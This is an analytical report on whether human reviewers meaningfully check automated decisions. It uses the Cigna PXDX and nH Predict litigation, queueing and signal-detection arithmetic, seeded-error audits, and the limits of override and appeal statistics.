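Suzanne Kisting-Leung and five other people sued Cigna in California over PXDX, in a case named after her. Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case and refused the rest in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When deciding such a request, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took.

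The judge dismissed all six claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms in their own plans that entitled them to payment. They had instead cited Cigna's coverage policy or general wording about "covered health services".

The judge allowed three plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, to continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. According to the complaint, their plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that its doctors did use the tool. The judge rejected the reading that this wording lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even while assuming that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans.

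The judge also let Dababneh and Abbas continue under California's unfair competition law, because state law allows only licensed professionals to issue denials based on medical necessity. He relied directly on review time, reasoning that if doctors spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they can't even be overseeing the algorithm. ERISA displaces many state laws on employee plans, but he found that this one still applies because it regulates insurance. In his reading, Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in exchange for letting a machine determine medical necessity.

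The other three, including Kisting-Leung, lost both of these claims because they couldn't show that PXDX had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PXDX denial produces a separate letter and that the records for these three contained none. The plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut this. Rentsch, by contrast, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PXDX, according to the complaint. Partly because of that letter, the judge found that he had brought his state claim too late. Cigna has since denied sending it.

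The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, and the two sides have since been exchanging evidence, some of it jointly with Snyder v. Cigna, a similar case in Connecticut. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 24 August names only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs and puts Cigna's production at nearly 2.1 million pages. In it, both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to seek permission to represent everyone in the same position. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has said the evidence will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and if the case goes to trial, a court may finally examine the logs behind that figure.

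### Why a backlog makes reviewers hurry

A team can pass the capacity test and still fall behind, because cases don't arrive evenly. If 40 arrive on Monday and none on Tuesday, the reviewers may fall behind on Monday even though they have spare hours on Tuesday.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary in a standard way. Write *u* for utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that the incoming work takes up, which is *VL*/*C*. The average case then waits

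*u* / (1 − *u*) × *L*

before the reviewer starts on it. At 80% utilisation that is 4 review-times, and at 95% it is 19. For a five-minute review the wait grows from 20 minutes to 95. At 100% or more the queue never settles, and it keeps growing until somebody changes something.

Real teams' waits can be shorter or longer than the model's estimate. When ten reviewers share one queue at 95% utilisation, the average wait is only about 1.7 times the average review time, because each new case goes to whoever is free first. Hard cases lengthen the wait, since every case behind a 32-minute review has to wait for it. With the mix of two-minute and 32-minute cases above, the average wait for a single reviewer is slightly more than double the figure from the simple formula.

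The same formula shows why hurrying is tempting. Suppose the reviewer at 95% utilisation cuts the average review from five minutes to four. Utilisation falls to 76%, and the average wait drops from 95 minutes to about 13. A manager who watches the backlog will see the shorter wait, but not the errors that the extra minute of review would have caught.

Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid. Examiners who are short of time apparently tend to grant the patent. A doctor who is short of time to review proposed denials would presumably also take the easier course and confirm them, though the patent research doesn't test this.

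A manager can relieve the pressure on reviewers by planning for spare time. At 80% utilisation, a reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day on average. That spare capacity lets the reviewer handle the extra cases on busy mornings, though it looks wasteful in a budget.

### Decisions that take effect at once

Some decisions take effect before a reviewer can act. Recruitment software may email a rejection within a second, and a platform may block a driver as soon as its software flags possible fraud. Review can come first only if the waiting time plus *L* is shorter than the interval before the decision takes effect, so no number of reviewers is enough when that interval is zero.

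Reviewers can pass the capacity test and still leave people waiting for days. Suppose a platform automatically suspends 200 drivers' accounts a day, 20 of them wrongly, and its reviewers also clear 200 a day but run three days behind. They have enough hours and may correct every error. Yet at any moment about 60 drivers are wrongly locked out (20 a day for three days), and each one who gets an account back has still lost three days' earnings.

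The organisation can often make time for review by holding the rejection email overnight or continuing to pay a benefit until someone has read the file. This works well when a delay does little harm. A bank that suspects a thief is emptying an account must freeze it immediately, but it can make the freeze temporary, so that it ends after, say, two hours unless a person has confirmed it. The limit gives the bank a reason to employ enough reviewers, because each missed deadline now harms the bank as well as the customer.

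### What the logs can show

An auditor who has an estimate of *L* can compare it with what the reviewers did. Most case-handling systems record when a user opens a case, opens a document and submits a decision. The auditor needs the individual log entries, because a monthly average can combine careful reviews with thousands of cases that reviewers merely clicked through.

| Log entries to compare | Sign of too little time | Another possible explanation |
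|---|---|---|
| Opening of the case and decision on it | Most reviews are shorter than the fastest careful one in the timing sample | The reviewer had read the case earlier |
| Successive decisions by the same reviewer | Dozens within a few seconds | The reviewer read the cases first and submitted them as a batch |
| Decisions and documents opened | Decisions on files that nobody opened | The main screen showed all the relevant evidence |
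| Decisions per shift and hours worked | More decisions than the shift allows at *L* | Several people shared one login |
| Review time and size of the backlog | Reviews get shorter as the backlog grows | Managers sent the easy cases through first |

Two of these signs together are much stronger evidence than either alone. A doctor who approves 50 denials in ten seconds may have spent the morning reading the files, but not if the document log shows that nobody opened them.

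Short review times are better evidence of inadequate review than long times are of careful review, because a case can stay open on a screen while the reviewer is at lunch. An average of six minutes therefore doesn't prove that anyone read for six minutes. Some organisations may respond to criticism by disabling the "approve" button for the first minute, which keeps shorter reviews out of the log but doesn't ensure that anyone spends that minute reading. In that case, the auditor should plot the times. Times for careful reviews of different cases vary widely, whereas reviewers who are waiting for the button produce a cluster at 61 or 62 seconds.

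## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who spends a full minute reading a decision may still miss an error in it. To find out how often that happens, an auditor can give reviewers decisions whose right answers are known, then count how many wrong decisions they correct and how many right ones they reverse. The auditor needs both counts because a reviewer who rejects every decision will catch every error.

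### Skill and readiness to object

Signal detection theory separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their tendency to give one of the two answers. Applied to review, it assumes that each automated decision looks to the reviewer somewhere between fine and wrong. Wrong decisions look worse on average, but some correct decisions look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer objects to any decision that looks worse than a certain cut-off.

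Sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. It measures how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, and it measures how readily the reviewer objects. An auditor can calculate both from the catch rate *c* and the share *f* of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse:

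*d'* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

*k* = −[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is the difference between the two converted rates, and the criterion, *k*, is their average with the sign reversed. A positive *k* means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative *k* means the reviewer objects readily.

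Teams A and B each reversed 8.7% of denials. Team A caught 60% of the errors and reversed 3% of the correct denials, which gives a *d'* of 2.13. Team B caught 20% of the errors and reversed 7.4% of the correct denials, which gives a *d'* of 0.60. A reviewer who reverses denials at random has a *d'* of zero, however many they reverse.

A manager can use this distinction to decide what to fix. New instructions or incentives can shift the criterion, but telling Team B to object more often would not make it better at telling wrong denials from correct ones. To catch 60% of the errors, as Team A does, Team B would have to reverse about 36% of the correct denials. Raising *d'* requires better information, more time, training or different people.

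### Eight hundred people look at faces

Face-recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system more secure because the software matches fewer pairs of strangers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice the false matches that remain.

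The study used false matches from four commercial algorithms at three security settings. The software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people at the loosest setting, and between one in 100,000 and one in a million at the strictest. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, on a seven-point scale from certain the people were different to certain they were the same. Nine pairs were false matches, three from each setting, and three were true matches.

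The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest, and *d'* fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also wrongly objected to 33% of the true matches (an answer of "not sure" counted as an objection). Misses more than doubled at the strictest setting, but detection fell only from 91.5% to 79%, not by more than half as Edakoth and colleagues write.

A strict face-matching threshold removes the false matches that are easiest to spot and leaves pairs of strangers who look alike. Something similar probably happens when an insurer or lender improves its software. It makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to recognise, so a catch rate measured on last year's errors could overstate the share that reviewers catch now.

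How well reviewers caught errors also varied by algorithm. At the strictest setting, *d'* ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across four algorithms that were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. This is a good idea, but the comparison rests on three false matches per algorithm at each setting, so one unusually deceptive pair could explain much of the difference.

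The experiment was easier than most real work. The volunteers had no time limit, the photographs were of high quality, and nobody told them what the algorithm had concluded. Three quarters of the pairs were errors, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". But the researchers made the task harder by picking the most similar pairs within each setting, and trained examiners would likely do better than these volunteers.

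### The same skill when errors are rare

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and its reviewers perform like the volunteers at the strictest setting. They catch 79% of the errors and object to 33% of the correct decisions. They therefore fix 158 errors and reverse 3,234 correct decisions, so fewer than one in 20 of their objections are right.

An organisation would presumably tell these reviewers to object less. If they reverse only 1% of the correct decisions (98) and their *d'* stays at 1.24, they catch about 14% of the errors (28), so the total number of errors still rises from 200 to 270.

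| Share of correct decisions reversed | Correct decisions reversed | Errors fixed at *d'* 1.24 | Errors fixed at *d'* 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3,234 | 158 | 196 |
| 10% | 980 | 97 | 178 |
| 1% | 98 | 28 | 114 |

If reviewers wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, they have to catch 49% of the errors to fix as many as they introduce, which takes a *d'* of about 2.3. If every error counts equally, reviewers with a *d'* of 1.24 should hardly ever object. At their best cut-off, they would fix about one error across the 10,000 decisions and introduce about one.

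The review at the 1% limit is worth having if leaving a wrong denial in place is at least 3.5 times as bad as reversing a correct one. At 33%, it has to be more than 20 times as bad.

These figures assume that both groups of cases follow bell curves of the same width and that reviewers can move the cut-off without losing skill. The 1% row is the most doubtful because it depends on the far end of the curve, where a small departure from the assumed shape changes the answer a lot. A *d'* a little above 1 has been found in experts as well as in untrained people looking at faces. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a *d'* of about 1.1.

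### Following the machine

The volunteers in the face study never saw the algorithm's verdict. Reviewers in an insurer's office usually do, and automation bias can then change what they make of the evidence. The mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists indicates how large the effect can be. The first 10 suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

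| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the help radiologists got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. To isolate the harm, an experiment also needs their ratings of the same mammograms without any suggestion. The "AI" was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than one would expect of a product in use. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

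Reviewers can also disagree with software often and still fail to stop its errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

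Participants followed both models equally often despite the warning, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and not automation bias.

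But the generic model still influenced the outcomes. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic model favoured men. An auditor who saw only how often the second group rejected the model's advice might have thought they were overseeing it vigorously.

### Rare errors and long shifts

People who search for something rare, such as airport baggage screeners and radiologists, tend to miss it when it appears. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed fewer and raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they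 needed less evidence to call a cell cancerous.

These students classified images rather than checking a machine's work, so 51.1% is not an estimate for claims reviewers. The direction of the result is still worrying, because only 2% of the decisions in the example above were wrong, compared with 75% of the pairs in the face study.

Adding a second and third reviewer doesn't necessarily help. If three reviewers each independently catch 30% of the errors and a reversal needs two votes, the panel catches only about 22%. Epping and colleagues observed this effect at 10% prevalence, where groups of seven students who voted missed a larger share of cancerous cells than the students did individually. If one objection is enough to reverse a decision, the three-person panel's catch rate rises to 66%, but false overrides also increase.

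A field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform tested a way to reduce the number of cancerous cells they missed. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned at once whether they had classified these correctly. The other images came without feedback, and 20% of them always showed cancerous cells. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images too, but they also raised more false alarms.

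Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With the known-answer images at 20%, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Other groups estimated how likely each cell was to be cancerous, and the researchers rescaled their estimates using the known-answer images. Those groups missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. Few review teams can put nine people on a case, however. Rescaling one person's estimates without also rescaling the group's made misses more common.

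There is less good evidence on vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention over a long stretch of similar cases. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI systems said they adjusted how closely they checked to suit the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. Some said their checking had slackened without their noticing at the time. They also described staying active without really thinking about the content, so frequent clicks in a log don't prove that a reviewer was attentive. These accounts are recollections and don't measure how many errors anyone missed.

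An organisation can measure vigilance by comparing reviewers' performance early and late in a shift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people disagree with the software less over time. A fall in disagreement is ambiguous on its own. Suppose a team catches 60% of known errors in the morning and 45% by late afternoon. If false overrides have also dropped from 3% to 1.2%, *d'* is unchanged and the reviewers have only become more reluctant to object. If false overrides are still 3%, *d'* has fallen from 2.13 to about 1.75, and the team has become worse at telling errors from correct decisions.

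### The hotline workers in Allegheny County

Reviewers sometimes notice that a score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to children from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

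A technical fault then made the tool calculate some scores from wrong data, for instance by counting a family's earlier contacts with public services as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

Workers investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that it should not have marked. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who followed up the investigated calls in that range offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the hotline workers had good reasons to investigate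 more of the underestimated calls.

The reviewers paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that scored as mandatory on the corrected figures, up from 58% before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit several features of the job. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct, and they had time to do so. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could overrule the tool, though they sometimes needed a supervisor's agreement. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would have lacked the first two advantages.

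It is unclear how long such resistance lasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined the hotline after the tool's introduction, and never learned to work without a score, would do as well. They also note that the tool displayed a score without explanation. Showing the underlying data might have exposed the fault or persuaded workers that they needn't check the original records.

The study was retrospective, so it can't establish which of these conditions mattered. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have produced, whether or not it was mistaken about the child. Workers who were good at noticing data faults might still miss cases in which the model worked as designed and was mistaken. Still, the study is unusual in covering trained workers who were handling real allegations. As *Human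 oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, much of the research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### Planting known errors in the queue

An organisation that wants to know what share of errors its reviewers catch has to test them on its own cases. Asking them how well they are doing won't work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

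An auditor can test reviewers by placing seeded cases, which contain known errors, in the ordinary queue. In one such test, physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They missed harmful omissions about as often as factual errors.

**Choosing the cases.** The best test cases are past decisions that an independent reviewer has since found wrong, such as denials overturned on external review. But people tend to appeal when they can see what went wrong, so these errors may be easier to catch than most. The auditor can add errors that experts found by re-examining a random sample of files, and can create others by taking a sound case and changing one fact or removing a document. Every test should include omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak,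 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all seven that no system found were omissions.

Two experts should agree on the right answer before a case goes into the test, but for some decisions they won't. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where a supplier's statistical measure and EU discrimination law may lead to different answers. If the auditor leaves these cases out, the catch rate covers only errors on which experts agree, and the auditor should say so when reporting it.

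The test also needs correct decisions, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. Experts can measure this without planting cases, by re-examining a random sample that the reviewers have just handled and counting the correct decisions the reviewers reversed. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the best system, which caught 71 out of 100 errors, could also have raised any number of false alarms.

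A seeded test case should arrive through the normal queue, with a full set of records and plausible dates, and the reviewers' managers shouldn't know which cases are seeded. Reviewers can know that tests take place, but not when. The auditor can check afterwards whether reviewers recognised the seeded cases by comparing how long they spent on seeded and ordinary ones. If they spent twice as long on the seeded cases, they probably recognised them. The software must also intercept the outcome so that no real person receives a letter or loses a payment because of the test.

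The number of seeded cases matters because people look harder when errors become common, as they did on the labelling platform. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong. Adding 20 seeded errors a day would nearly double the error rate reviewers see, so the auditor would be measuring a team that was more alert than usual. Adding five a day raises the rate only from 2% to about 2.5%, and still gives 100 seeded cases in 20 working days.

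For the same reason, the auditor should hold back the results until the test is over. An organisation might prefer to keep planting errors indefinitely and tell reviewers at once when they miss one, to keep them alert. That could be worthwhile, but it changes how the team works and may increase false overrides, so the organisation should measure false overrides too.

### Calculating the catch rate

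If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of seeded errors. Here it is 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. With 400 seeded errors the margin is 4.8 points. With 20 it would be about 21 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good team from a poor one. The formula breaks down when the rate is near 0% or 100% or the test is small, and the auditor should then use a Wilson interval, a variant that most statistical software can calculate.

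Suppose experts also re-examine 300 correct decisions and find that reviewers reversed nine of them, or 3%. The Wilson interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The acceptable reversal rate depends on how often the software is wrong. If 10% of its decisions are wrong, the whole interval is below the break-even limit of 6.7%. If only 2% are wrong, the limit is 1.2%, and in 10,000 decisions the same team would fix 120 errors and introduce 294.

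The margin also assumes that the 100 results are independent, which they rarely are. For example, a careless reviewer who sees ten seeded errors may miss most of them. If ten reviewers each see ten errors and the correlation between one reviewer's results is a modest 0.1, the 100 results carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the margin widens from 9.6 to about 13 points. Giving every reviewer the same ten errors causes a similar problem, because the result depends heavily on those ten.

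Finally, the seeded errors may not resemble real ones, as Litvak warns about his own. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong billing codes but only 20% of denials based on an incomplete file. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 55%. If 90% of the software's real errors come from incomplete files and the rest are wrong billing codes, reviewers catch only 27% of real errors. The auditor should report a separate catch rate for each type of error, and combine the rates only after estimating how common each type is. That estimate requires a random audit of live decisions.

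### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

A seeded-case test shows how many errors reviewers miss, but not whether they miss them because of the software's suggestion. To find out, the auditor can have reviewers read each file and record a judgement before they see the suggestion, then make a final decision after they see it.

Suppose reviewers judge 70 of 100 seeded errors correctly on their own, but only 45 after they see the software's output. More training in the subject would do little for this team, because they can already recognise most of the errors but lose more than a third of those catches after seeing the output. If they judge only 45 correctly on their own, they need better files, more time or more knowledge, since automation bias isn't the main problem. The auditor should also count changes on correct decisions, because seeing the output may lead reviewers to drop objections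 that were wrong.

When reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the system's output, they can become more willing to defend that answer, so they may catch more errors than they do on their usual screen. To measure the difference, the auditor can randomly choose half the seeded cases to show with the output hidden at first, and show the rest as usual.

An organisation could also permanently require reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. A judgement recorded in advance at least shows that the disagreement was honest. However, forming a view from scratch makes each review longer and may leave the team short of hours, so the procedure may be practical only for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones.

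Hiding the software's output from reviewers is pointless if they can infer it from which cases they are sent. A doctor who receives only proposed denials knows the output before opening the file. To prevent this, the insurer would have to mix in some claims that the software had marked for approval, and pay doctors to read those as well.

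## Reading override, appeal and re-examination figures

An organisation that has never tested its reviewers with seeded cases can still count how often they override the software in their ordinary work and how often appeals succeed. A few organisations have also re-examined old cases. These figures are easy to obtain, and people tend to quote them with more confidence than is justified.

### What a 1% override rate means

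Reviewers reverse both wrong and correct decisions, so the override rate *r* is a sum:

*r* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

As before, *b* is the base rate of error, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. An auditor who knows only *r* has one equation with three unknowns.

Suppose two insurers each propose 10,000 denials, and each reports an override rate of about 1%. The first insurer's software is wrong 1% of the time, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. The second insurer's software is wrong 20% of the time, and its reviewer reverses one case in a hundred at random and approves the rest.

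| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials proposed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong denials corrected | 90 | 20 |
| Correct denials reversed | 10 | 80 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 20 | 2,060 |

The idle reviewer's override rate would stay at 1% even if the software made twice as many errors. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret, because a fall from 3% to 1% could mean that the supplier fixed the software or that the reviewers stopped checking carefully.

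A high override rate is more informative. If reviewers reverse 40% of decisions, then *b* and *f* must add up to at least 40%, so either the software or the reviewers are doing badly.

The auditor should also check the denominator of the override rate. If software decides 100,000 cases and reviewers see 2,000 of them and reverse 200, the override rate is 10% of reviewed cases but only 0.2% of all decisions. Some corrections are not counted as overrides, such as when a reviewer corrects a wrong date of birth and runs the software again.

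### Pressure to agree

An override rate can also be low because disagreeing with the algorithm counts against the reviewer. NaviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, managed nursing-home care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicted how long they would need to stay. Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news outlet STAT, describe internal documents that set a target for case managers. In 2022 they had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 the limit was less than 1%.

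The company calculated the difference across all of a manager's patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay for 101. One manager had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the manager would have had 4.6 extra days in total, or about four hours per patient. A manager could still let one patient stay another week if enough others left early.

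The case managers assembled the records, ran the algorithm and chose whether to press for more days or recommend a denial, but a physician made the decision. A target for case managers therefore reduces the number of disagreements that reach the physician. An auditor who looked only at the physicians might find few overrides because few case managers had asked for one.

UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that their supervisors were fixated on the target. Amber Lynch, the only one who gave her name, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

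Meeting the target wouldn't show that the predictions were accurate, either. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave around then whether or not they have recovered. The match between predicted and actual stays then measures how closely staff followed the algorithm.

Even without a target, a little extra work can discourage staff from disagreeing with a recommendation. The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends the next immigration action for staff to consider. Privacy International, a campaign group that examined training materials disclosed by the Home Office, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

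In a freedom of information dispute, which the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) settled in the Home Office's favour, the Home Office said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until somebody enters the action in a separate casework system. The ICO accepted that IPIC does not make automated decisions. None of this conflicts with Privacy International's point about reasons, but the two sides disagree about the tool's reach. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations and bail conditions, while the Home Office says the tool only suggests which cases to work on first.

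Asking officials for reasons is sensible, since an auditor will want to read them. But if officials must explain only rejections, one who is unsure can finish sooner by accepting the recommendation. The Home Office could ask for a one-sentence reason for every decision, or for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances as well as on rejections. It already checks a random sample of data for its rules every year, and this check would expose wrong acceptances if the checkers also reopened the cases.

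Pressure like this makes reviewers more reluctant to object. Suppose a new target leads Team A, from the earlier example, to reverse only 0.5% of correct denials instead of 3%, while its *d'* stays the same. Its catch rate drops from 60% to about 33%, and its override rate falls from 8.7% to 3.7%. A manager could mistake the lower override rate for a sign that the software had improved. A regulator who responded by requiring a minimum override rate would create the opposite problem, because reviewers can meet a minimum by reversing cases at random.

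### What successful appeals show

Appeals seem to be better evidence because somebody reviews the case again. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the figures that these insurers report to the government. In 2024 they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Only 11.5% of those denials were appealed to the insurer, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered.

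The 80.7% overturn rate covers only the 11.5% of denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. Even if every overturned denial was an error and every upheld one was correct, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%, because the other 88.5% were never appealed. The lower bound is the share overturned on appeal (11.5% × 80.7%), and the upper bound is every denial except the 2.2% upheld on appeal.

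More generally, let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *w* the share of appeals that succeed. The share of wrong denials lies between

*a* × *w* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *w*).

The distance between these limits is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. A higher success rate raises both limits by the same amount.

An auditor can narrow the range by assuming that people appeal the worst denials, so the uncontested ones are wrong less often. The upper limit then falls to 80.7%. The assumption is plausible when a hospital's billing office chooses which denials to appeal, but less plausible when patients have to do it, since some may be too ill to appeal a denial that is plainly wrong. Random sampling avoids the assumption, which is why the HHS OIG study needed only 250 payment denials.

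Comparisons between insurers have the same problem. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, but people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so anything from 0.8% to 99.2% of its denials could have been wrong. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022, compared with more than 80% in Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. This gap doesn't show that private insurers get a larger share of denials wrong, because people appealed only 6.4% of traditional Medicare's denials, and anything from 1.8% to 95.4% of those denials could have been wrong. The two programmes also require prior authorization for different services, and success rates vary widely by service. Within traditional Medicare, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment and supplies succeeded, compared with 22.2% for certain outpatient hospital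 services.

### When an overturned denial wasn't a mistake

Even the 9.3% depends on treating every overturned denial as an error. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment. In that case, the denial was correct based on the file, even though the treatment was justified. An auditor has to decide whether to judge denials by what was in the file or by what the patient needed. A good reviewer might notice that a document was missing and ask for it. If missing documents explained half the successful appeals, the lower limit would drop to about 4.6%.

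The patient's condition may also have worsened between the denial and the appeal, or the insurer may have given in because contesting the case would cost more than the treatment. The 80.7% also includes partial successes, so a patient who asks for 14 therapy sessions, gets none and wins two on appeal adds as much to it as one who wins all 14.

Upheld denials can also be wrong. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and nH Predict projected a 15-day stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly after that, while she still couldn't put weight on the leg. She lost her first two appeals, to the insurer and to an outside body, before a judge found that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and should pay in full.

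The risk is probably greater when the organisation reviews its own decisions. In British immigration cases, an internal Home Office review replaced many rights of appeal to a tribunal about ten years ago. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found the system "a long way from working in the way that was intended". A low success rate for applicants in such a system could mean that the first decisions were good or that the reviews were poor.

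Appeal figures also tend to count denials, although people care about what happens to patients. In July 2022, naviHealth began issuing payment denials for Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery. His wife Gloria appealed three in a row and won the first two. That is a 67% success rate by the usual measure, but he went home after the third appeal failed and was back in hospital the next day.

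### The alleged 90% error rate

Hilton (2025) reports in *Minnesota judge* that patients and their heirs who are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict claim it has "a 90% error rate". They also say that very few patients appeal. If the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, we can infer almost nothing from it about the denials that nobody appealed. For example, if patients appealed 1% of denials, anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9% of all denials could have been wrong.

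nH Predict produces a number of days, not a denial, and UnitedHealth says that only medical directors decide on coverage. Calculating an error rate for the algorithm would require defining how many days off counts as an error and establishing how long each patient needed care, which may differ from how long the insurer paid for it.

The allegation could still be true, because wrong denials may be very common among patients who never appeal. A public agency in Michigan found that uncontested errors can be common.

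### Michigan goes back over its fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS identify fraud and impose penalties. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant called Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear herself.

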